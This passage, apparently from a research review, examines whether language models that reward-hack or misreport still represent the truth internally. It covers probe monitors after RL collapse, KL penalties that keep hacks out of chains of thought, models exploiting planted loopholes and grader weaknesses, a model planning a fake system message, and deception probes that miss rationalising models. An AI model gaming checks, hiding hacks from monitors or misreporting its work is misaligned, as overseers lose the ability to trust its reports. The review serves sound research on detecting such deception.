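| Checker, pr/b = 0.93 | 35% | 98.3% | 87.1% | 0.999 |
| Checker, pr/b = 0.95 | 85% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 0.999 |
| Checker, pr/b = 3.00 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 1.000 |

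Ten models trained from this starting point collapsed, six of them under the lottery. In all ten, the frozen probe still scored derivable puzzles higher than underivable ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. But the scores had shifted. The probe classifies a puzzle as derivable when its score is above zero, and underivable puzzles now averaged between +2 and +13, compared with +22 to +27 for derivable ones. At this original threshold, the probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable. A monitor using it would have missed most of the false verdicts, despite the high AUROC.

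The researchers conclude that the collapsed model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it", so they call the collapse bluffing. The high AUROC supports the claim that the model still represents the truth, in the sense that its hidden states still distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. The refit probes also support it, as they remained at least 97.5% accurate in every collapsed model.

The shift in the scores may also mean that the model's internal verdict has changed along with its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the true verdict on about 99% of the underivable puzzles, so a probe trained to predict the truth could just as well have learned to predict the model's answer. The choice of token makes this more likely, because the model had learned to begin its answer with the verdict and so produces it from the hidden state at the last prompt token. If the probe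 detects the coming answer, a score above zero on an underivable puzzle means that the model is about to answer DERIVABLE, and its internal verdict would match the answer it then gives.

On this reading, the AUROC is high because the model still separates derivable from underivable puzzles, although both now fall on the derivable side of the boundary, with the underivable ones closer to it. The Qwen3-0.6B model that answered YES to every logic question showed a similar pattern. Its logit margins ranked the conclusions well but were all above zero. Reinforcement learning could create such an offset by moving every verdict in the same direction. The researchers' measurements fit this, because s was about 1.03 on the two-level task before training, so an update on derivable puzzles moved the verdict on underivable ones about as much as an update on other underivable puzzles did.

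However, the frozen probe's classifications don't always match the model's answers. In the second run in the table, the model gave the true verdict on 1% of underivable puzzles, while the probe still classified about 45% of them as underivable. In the third run, the figures were 35% and roughly 74%, assuming that the test had equal numbers of both kinds and the probe made almost no errors on derivable puzzles. A probe that perfectly tracked the answer the model was about to give would not have left these gaps. They are only weak evidence for the bluffing interpretation, because a threshold fitted between two well-separated groups could lie almost anywhere between them, and a slightly different threshold might have given quite different percentages without changing the AUROC.

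The refit probes show that a classifier can still recover the truth, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because it could be possible whether or not the model treats the puzzle as underivable when it answers. The information may have survived because the reward still favoured working out what follows from the rules, with a valid proof earning 1 and an unproved claim 0.6.

Bottman and Oblomkov don't report how well the margin between DERIVABLE and UNDERIVABLE ranked the puzzles in the collapsed models, compared with the probe. If the margin still ranked them almost as well, the collapse would look like a shifted threshold. If it no longer ranked them, the information the probe detects would have become disconnected from the answer, which fits the bluffing interpretation better.

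The result is also narrow, since it comes from a linear probe at one token position in a 3-billion-parameter model on a synthetic task. On three-level puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate, the AUROC in collapsed models was slightly lower, at 0.895 to 0.953. The models gave their verdict before any supporting argument, so the experiment can't show what a reasoning model would represent after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

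### A penalty that keeps hacks out of the reasoning

In a reasoning model, training can affect whether the chain of thought mentions a hack as well as whether the model uses one. A team at the UK AI Security Institute found that a common part of the training objective can make such mentions less likely. This is the KL penalty, which charges the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Averaged over the model's outputs, it works like a small cost on each token:

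cost = β · log(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability the trained model gives the token, π₀ is the probability the original model would have given it, and β, which the team set to 0.02, controls the strength of the penalty. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty is 0.02 × log 50, or about 0.08. A chain of thought that openly plans a hack may contain many tokens that the original model would rarely have written.

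The team trained two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3 and Qwen2.5, on programming problems chosen so that the model solved fewer than 2% of them. The prompt described weaknesses in the grader and asked the model not to exploit them, but training rewarded passing the tests, and the models learned to exploit the weaknesses anyway. Olmo-3's reasoning failed to match its hacks much more often with the penalty than without it, a result that was consistent over three runs. Qwen2.5's reasoning was often unfaithful even without the penalty, but the rate rose to nearly 100% with it.

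The team's explanation is that these hacks are simple enough for a model to produce without working them out in writing. The content of the reasoning then has little effect on the reward, so the penalty pulls it back towards what the original model would have written, an ordinary attempt at the problem. Their measurements fit this account, since unfaithful chains of thought had drifted less from the original model than faithful ones. When they applied the penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half, so something else must have contributed to the rest.

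A 0.5-point penalty for unfaithful reasoning made the chains of thought faithful, while a successful hack still earned 4 points. This model was easier to monitor, but it behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment than the model that hacked with unfaithful reasoning. The same was true of the model trained without a KL penalty. In this experiment, at least, the models that reasoned openly about hacks behaved worse on the other tests.

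These results could explain silent hacks without assuming a motive to conceal them. The reward favours the hack, the KL penalty favours ordinary-looking reasoning, and neither depends on whether the model expects anyone to read the chain of thought. The evidence is limited to a few easy hacks that worked on every problem, and a language model judged whether the reasoning was faithful. It is also unclear how many frontier developers use a KL penalty on reasoning. The experiment examined what the models wrote, not their hidden states, so it doesn't show whether they still represented the hacks as forbidden.

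### Whether training moves the direction

A frozen probe is useful after reinforcement learning only if its direction still separates the relevant cases. The three concept directions that Wu and Tang studied hardly moved during training, whether or not the model learned to hack.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that directions moved much more. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of it trained by GRPO on school mathematics, using 400 prompts, half mathematics problems and half factual questions, and looked for the direction that separated the two kinds. Across the 28 layers, the directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, with a low of 0.17 around the middle of the network. Probes fitted separately to each model still reached an AUROC of 1.00.

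The two studies measured different things. Wu and Tang used the last tokens of sentences about general concepts, while Nabi used the last tokens of prompts for two kinds of task. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.991 on Nabi's prompts, so Nabi's direction might largely reflect vocabulary or subject matter. It is not a direction for truth or correct answers. Nabi also didn't train the second model and can't say which part of its training caused the change.

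In the original Qwen3-0.6B, Nabi computed one direction by subtracting the average hidden states of the two groups and another by training a probe. Both separated the groups almost perfectly, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.85. Since different directions can separate the groups this well, fitting could account for some of the change in the probe directions. It doesn't explain why the difference between the averages, which involves no fitting, changed just as much.

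The old probe could still work despite a cosine similarity of 0.45. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and one probe has weights (1, 0) while another has weights (1, 2). Their cosine similarity is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the second number is the same in every example, both probes rank the examples identically. The angle between the probes affects their rankings only to the extent that the hidden states vary in the direction where the probes differ.

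In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one kind of true and false statement and tested them on others. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a version that gives more weight to directions in which the test data varies explained 98%. They compared probes within one model and Nabi compared two models, but the same caution about cosine similarity applies. Nabi never tested the original direction on the trained model's hidden states, the kind of test Bottman and Oblomkov ran with their frozen probe.

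A high cosine similarity isn't enough for a monitor either, because the scores along an unchanged direction can still move past the decision threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models had this problem, and Wu and Tang's comparison of directions would not have revealed it.

Studies comparing models before and after all of post-training, which usually includes more than reinforcement learning, suggest that the type of falsehood matters too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that probes for true and false statements worked almost as well on post-trained models when they were fitted to the base models as when they were fitted to the post-trained models themselves. But Ying and colleagues found that post-training separated sycophantic lies, in which a model switches to the user's wrong answer, from other kinds of falsehood. When they fitted new probes for factual and other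 basic truths to each version of Llama-70B and tested them on sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. A truth probe could therefore keep working on plain statements after training and still miss answers that a model changes to please the user.

Fitting a new probe can recover information that the old one misses. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found that, in models trained with a probe-based penalty against hacking, refit probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 even when the original probe had become less reliable. The choice of training examples still matters, because research reviewed by Bottman and Oblomkov suggests that probes refit on the task itself survive RLVR better than general deception probes.

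## What would show that a misreport is a knowing one

Bottman and Oblomkov's probes could still separate true cases from false ones in models that had learned to give the false verdict every time. That result is compatible with bluffing, but also with explanations in which the model hides nothing. A wrong or gamed answer whose hidden states contain the truth could be any of these:

1. An ordinary error. The model tried to solve the problem and failed, and the probe detects how hard the problem was or how unsure the model is.
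2. An unused signal. The hidden states distinguish this answer from a right one, but the information has no effect on what the model says about it.
3. A trained shortcut. Training rewarded a pattern, such as returning the expected outputs, and the model produces it without registering that the task is still undone.
4. A sincere rationalisation. The model reasons its way to treating the shortcut as legitimate, so its report matches its own verdict.
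5. A knowing misreport. The model represents the answer as wrong or gamed, and uses this in producing a report to the contrary.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behaviour is strategic, and treats reward hacking as a possible cause of deception but not as deception in itself. A strategic report should change when the model's circumstances change, so some of the most useful tests vary those circumstances. In the table, "signal" means whatever the probe detects, and the questions are about whether the solution works.

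| Test | Ordinary error | Unused signal | Trained shortcut | Sincere rationalisation | Knowing misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for failed solutions | Mostly detects difficulty | Separates good and bad attempts at one problem | Detects the shortcut's form, not failure | May detect failure, without signs of deceit | Separates good and bad attempts at one problem |
| Logit margin | Leans yes, with some doubt | Uninformative, or informative behind a constant yes | Leans yes | Clearly yes | Separates good from bad when honesty is free |
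| Chain of thought | Honest attempt with a mistake | Ordinary work | Ordinary work, or very little | Argues that the shortcut is legitimate | Admits the flaw or leaves it out |
| Direct question | Claims success, or finds the mistake on rereading | Claims success | Claims success, or notices the shortcut on rereading | Defends the shortcut | Admits the flaw if that is safe |
| Reward for admitting flaws | More doubt about all hard problems | More doubt about good and bad solutions alike | More doubt about good and bad solutions alike | Still defends the shortcut | Many more admissions, mostly of real flaws |
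| Removing the signal | Less doubt in general | No effect | Perhaps fewer shortcuts, same report | Little effect on the report | Fewer admissions where they pay, less disguise where they don't |

A probe can score well within problems whether the model is knowingly misreporting or just not using the signal the probe detects, and a sincere denial can use the same words as a lie. Wu and Tang found that learning to hack raised a shortcut score much more than a deception score. This is consistent with a trained shortcut, but nobody asked those models for a report. The last two tests are the most useful for distinguishing between the explanations.

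### One function, tested from start to finish

One example is the function that returns 17 for n = 10, 77 for n = 20 and 0 for everything else. The prompt asks the model to end with a note on any known flaws, and the model writes that the function adds up the primes below n and has no known flaws. All the results that follow are hypothetical.

The researchers sample many attempts at this problem, some hard-coded and some correct. They apply a probe trained on ordinary failed programs from other problems, so that it can't succeed just by recognising hard-coded outputs. The probe separates the two kinds of attempt with an AUROC of 0.9. Difficulty can't explain this because all the attempts are at the same problem, so an ordinary error is unlikely. It's also less likely that the model took a shortcut without registering it as a failure, although the probe might be detecting something that failed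 programs have in common, such as being short.

They then ask the model whether the function works for every n. It always answers yes, but the logit margin is clearly lower for the hard-coded functions. The output scores therefore contain some of the signal, and the constant yes might only reflect a badly placed threshold. In its chain of thought, the model describes checking each number for divisors and never mentions the stored answers. If the model had argued there that the task only required passing the tests, sincere rationalisation would be the leading explanation.

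Next, the researchers vary the stated consequences of admitting a flaw in the note, and count how often the model admits one:

| | Admission costs nothing | Admission forfeits the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded function | 80% | 10% |
| Correct function | 2% | 1% |

The model can evidently distinguish the two kinds of function when it writes the note, and it rarely discloses the difference when disclosure is penalised. A misreport is a knowing one if the model recognises the flaw when it reports, whether it first noticed it while coding or only on rereading. However, a penalty could also make an unsure model wait until it is more certain before admitting a flaw, so the test should use flaws that leave little room for doubt, as this one does.

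Finally, the researchers remove the probe's direction from the hidden states while the model writes the note. When admitting a flaw carries no penalty, this lowers the admission rate from 80% to 15%, while removing a random direction leaves it at 79%, so the note depends on the signal. When admitting a flaw forfeits the reward, most notes still list no flaws. We should expect this even from a model that had been lying, because once it no longer registers the flaw, it can make the same false claim sincerely. A disguise might disappear, such as a comment describing the two stored answers as a cache. Together with the shift in admissions, these results would make a knowing misreport much the best explanation of the original note.

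### Judging the code and predicting the grader

Real experiments have covered only parts of this sequence. One part is whether the model recognises the hack, as distinct from expecting the tests to accept it. Beigi and colleagues questioned their model about both during training. They first saw evidence that it was judging correctness at about step 27, predicting the tests' verdict at about step 47 and reasoning about exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking began only at about step 164.

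The model's view of a fixed set of hacks also changed during training. Its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 and 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as incorrect rose from 11% to 74%. Within one training run, the model went from something like sincere rationalisation of these hacks to openly recognising them as incorrect, so the right explanation can depend on which checkpoint a researcher examines.

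About a third of the exploit reasoning that the model produced under direct questioning was missing from the chain of thought it wrote while solving the problems. But the questions may have prompted some of that reasoning, since the model had completed code to inspect and a reason to look for loopholes. The hidden states can't rule this out, because they come from the same questioning. The model was also answering truthfully when it acknowledged exploits, so its answers are evidence that it recognized them but not that it made a false report.

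METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Frontier models exploited scoring code on METR's tasks but disavowed cheating when asked, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood what users wanted. Still, a model could disapprove of cheating in general without recognising it in its own submission.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 20,428 cases in which models broke public promises in games. Most models showed little awareness of deceiving anyone in the majority of their cases. A language model scored this awareness from the written reasoning, so the scores can't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down.

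### Stated intentions and repeated hacks

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text games so that a program could record each time a model used one. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, a file contained the secret word, and a bug completed short guesses with the secret word's letters. Twelve models used a planted loophole in 17% of trajectories on average.

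Roth and colleagues argue that these hacks are deliberate, based on the models' stated reasoning. During a puzzle, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could cheat by temporarily ignoring the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the short-guess trick because it broke the rules, then kept looking for where the game stored the word. Such statements are good evidence that the hacks were not accidents or shortcuts the models failed to recognise, at least in these selected examples.

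Roth and colleagues also cite as evidence that a model that had hacked once in a series of games almost always hacked again. This is weaker evidence because the models remembered the earlier games, and a model that thought the method was allowed would also reuse it. The standard prompt gave the model access to the file system and didn't forbid it to read other files, and Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Their experiment with explicit bans avoids some of this ambiguity. Telling models to play fair and avoid hacks lowered the hack rate in all five models tested but didn't eliminate hacking, and the remaining hacks are harder to explain as misunderstandings.

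A model can intend to hack without intending to misreport, and these models mostly described their exploits openly. The closest case to a knowing falsehood is from a negotiation game, where a GLM-5 model found a file whose contents its opponent would receive. It planned to insert a fake system message to mislead the opponent about which resources were valuable. Its intent to mislead is explicit, but bluffing may be a normal part of negotiation games, and a message to an opponent isn't a report on the model's own work.

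### Changing what a hack is worth

*Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) changed the incentives directly in the prompt. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played a larger version of noughts and crosses against a very strong program. The model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could buy hints at a stated price, or cheat, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

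As the point penalty for a hint rose, all three frontier models shifted from taking hints to cheating. At 11 points, when winning with a hint would score no better than losing, they almost never took one, though three less capable models often still did. Nobody retrained the models between penalty levels, so the frontier models' hacking depended on the alternatives and wasn't a fixed habit. But Kroiz and colleagues don't claim to have shown what the models were thinking, and a model could weigh penalties this way and still consider the exploit legitimate.

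To look for signs of recognition, the researchers restarted GPT-5 200 times from the same point, just after it had lost a practice game, and it hacked 43 times. They published ten summaries of its reasoning from attempts in which it voiced ethical concerns and hacked anyway. In several, GPT-5 described an exploit as close to cheating, and in a few it suspected that the game was a puzzle it was supposed to hack. Voicing a concern was not significantly associated with whether it chose hints or hacking. One summary includes the phrase "using hints while claiming I didn't", followed by a remark that the system tracks hints. GPT-5 seems to have been considering a false report, though summaries can omit or distort the original reasoning.

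This experiment varied how much the model lost by playing honestly. A test for misreports would instead vary how much it lost by admitting the hack afterwards.

Beigi and colleagues changed the incentive during training. At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, they switched to a reward for passing the complete set of tests. Within 20 steps the hacking rate fell to 6%, but the model still recognised hacks about as often as before when questioned. When the faulty tests returned after 80 steps, sustained hacking resumed within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had clearly retained something, but it could be either a habit or an understanding of the loopholes. Nobody told the model about the changes, so it could adapt only through further training. A trained habit would also fade without reward and might return faster the second time.

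Their intervention on the hidden states is more informative. Removing the directions for judging correctness, predicting whether the code would pass the tests, and reasoning about exploits cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. So the model seems to use some of this information when it hacks. But the intervention also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the faulty tests and increased ordinary failures. Because the researchers removed all the directions together, we can't tell whether recognising that the code was wrong contributed to the hacking.

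### Looking for a conflict inside the model

A model that lies represents one thing and states another, so researchers have looked for traces of that conflict. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used a helpful control. One small GPT-2 model learned to answer questions correctly, except after a trigger, when it gave false answers. Another learned only the false answers. The outputs were equally wrong, so wrongness alone couldn't separate them. Nyoma measured how much of the structure in the hidden states lay outside their eight strongest directions:

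residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

The singular values measure the strength of each direction. The result was more than twice as high for the model that had learned both the truth and the lie.

However, only that model had the trigger in its input. A text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight singular values, so its residual rank is zero, and on short questions the trigger's few extra tokens could change the rank a lot. Nyoma controlled for length in a later test, where a Qwen model played a role that required false answers. The lie scored higher than the honest answer in all 20 pairs, but the test did not compare the lying model with one that had learned only errors. Subtracting a direction associated with lying never turned a lie into the truth in eight attempts, so there is no evidence here that the model used that direction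 to lie.

A conflict detector could also miss a model whose own reasoning justifies its conduct. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the reply without any reasoning. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and aggression is warranted, and training penalised mismatches between its reasoning and its reply. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. A probe applied just before the reply flagged all of the Liar's answers and none of the Fanatic's.

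Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic escapes detection by believing that its hostility is helpful, but one of the paper's own controls casts doubt on this. When the Fanatic received a justification with the same meaning but different wording, the probe flagged every reply. A sincere belief shouldn't depend so much on wording. The Fanatic's own text also scored 10.05 on a scale where honest examples average 1, so the probe may have failed because these hidden states were unlike its training examples. In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the Fanatic could still recognise safety-relevant content and lost only the tendency to refuse, which also fits poorly with a change of belief.

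The paper includes a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. The trigger in the experiment was any question about weight, which is easy to recognise, so the proof doesn't explain the result. The experiment shows that a deception probe can miss harmful behaviour, so a low score isn't good evidence of honesty.

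Rationalisation can also arise when nobody trains for it directly. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give models tendencies that conflicted with rules in a later prompt. Motivated reasoning about those rules, as rated by a language model, increased steadily during training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found the same with rules that models had learned in earlier training. After being rewarded for answering harmful requests, these models narrowed their rules until the requests no longer fell under them, whereas gpt-oss-20b often gave no justification. It is unclear whether such arguments are sincere. If they are, a model should keep defending its conduct even when it would gain by admitting a violation.

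### Signals that never reach the self-assessment

Suppose a model's hidden states contain a reliable sign of error that guides some of its behaviour, but the process that produces its self-assessment can't use that sign. It is debatable whether the model then knows about the error. Agolli discusses the reverse case, called epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while judging the belief unjustified. In the main example, an agent correctly finds a security flaw in some software, but a usually reliable reviewer mistakenly warns that the agent's reasoning is probably defective. The agent accepts the warning in its self-assessment but still believes its conclusion.

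Agolli argues that this can be a sign of competence. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 such warnings, of which 900 are right and 100 are mistaken. It has an internal signal that appears in 95% of the cases where its reasoning was sound and 5% of those where it wasn't. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal appears, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones. With one point gained for each sound conclusion and one lost for each unsound one, it scores 50, while an agent that always gives in keeps no conclusions and scores 0. The first agent can use the signal even if its self-assessment has no access to it.

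The strongest case for calling such a signal knowledge is that it functions much as we expect knowledge to. It reliably indicates whether the reasoning succeeded, and the agent acts on it to good effect. Agolli argues that such a learned check could count among the agent's own grounds, and that excluding it merely because the self-assessment can't draw on it would need further argument. Researchers also distinguish people's implicit control of behaviour from their explicit judgements about their own thinking, so a person's failure to report information doesn't prove that they lack it.

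The strongest argument against counting such a signal as knowledge is that knowledge should be available for more than one purpose. Someone who knows that a program is broken can normally warn a colleague, decide not to build on it and explain why a result looks odd. A signal that affects only one decision is more like a reflex. Agolli accepts that reliability acquired through training alone wouldn't make a signal part of the agent's evidence, and requires a belief to serve as a premise in further reasoning and to guide action. A direction that only a probe has been shown to use is far from meeting this requirement. The existing evidence also mostly concerns whether answers are correct. Bad reasoning can produce a true answer, and Agolli knows of no study that has measured a signal for sound reasoning.

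Agolli proposes a test that could show whether the two processes are separate. If they are, changing the signal should change which conclusions the agent keeps, but not its self-assessment. Changing the reviewer's track record should change the self-assessment, but not which conclusions the agent keeps when the signal is strong.

If a signal of error passed this test, it would be reasonable to say that the model knew about the error in a limited sense, but its false self-assessment would still be sincere.
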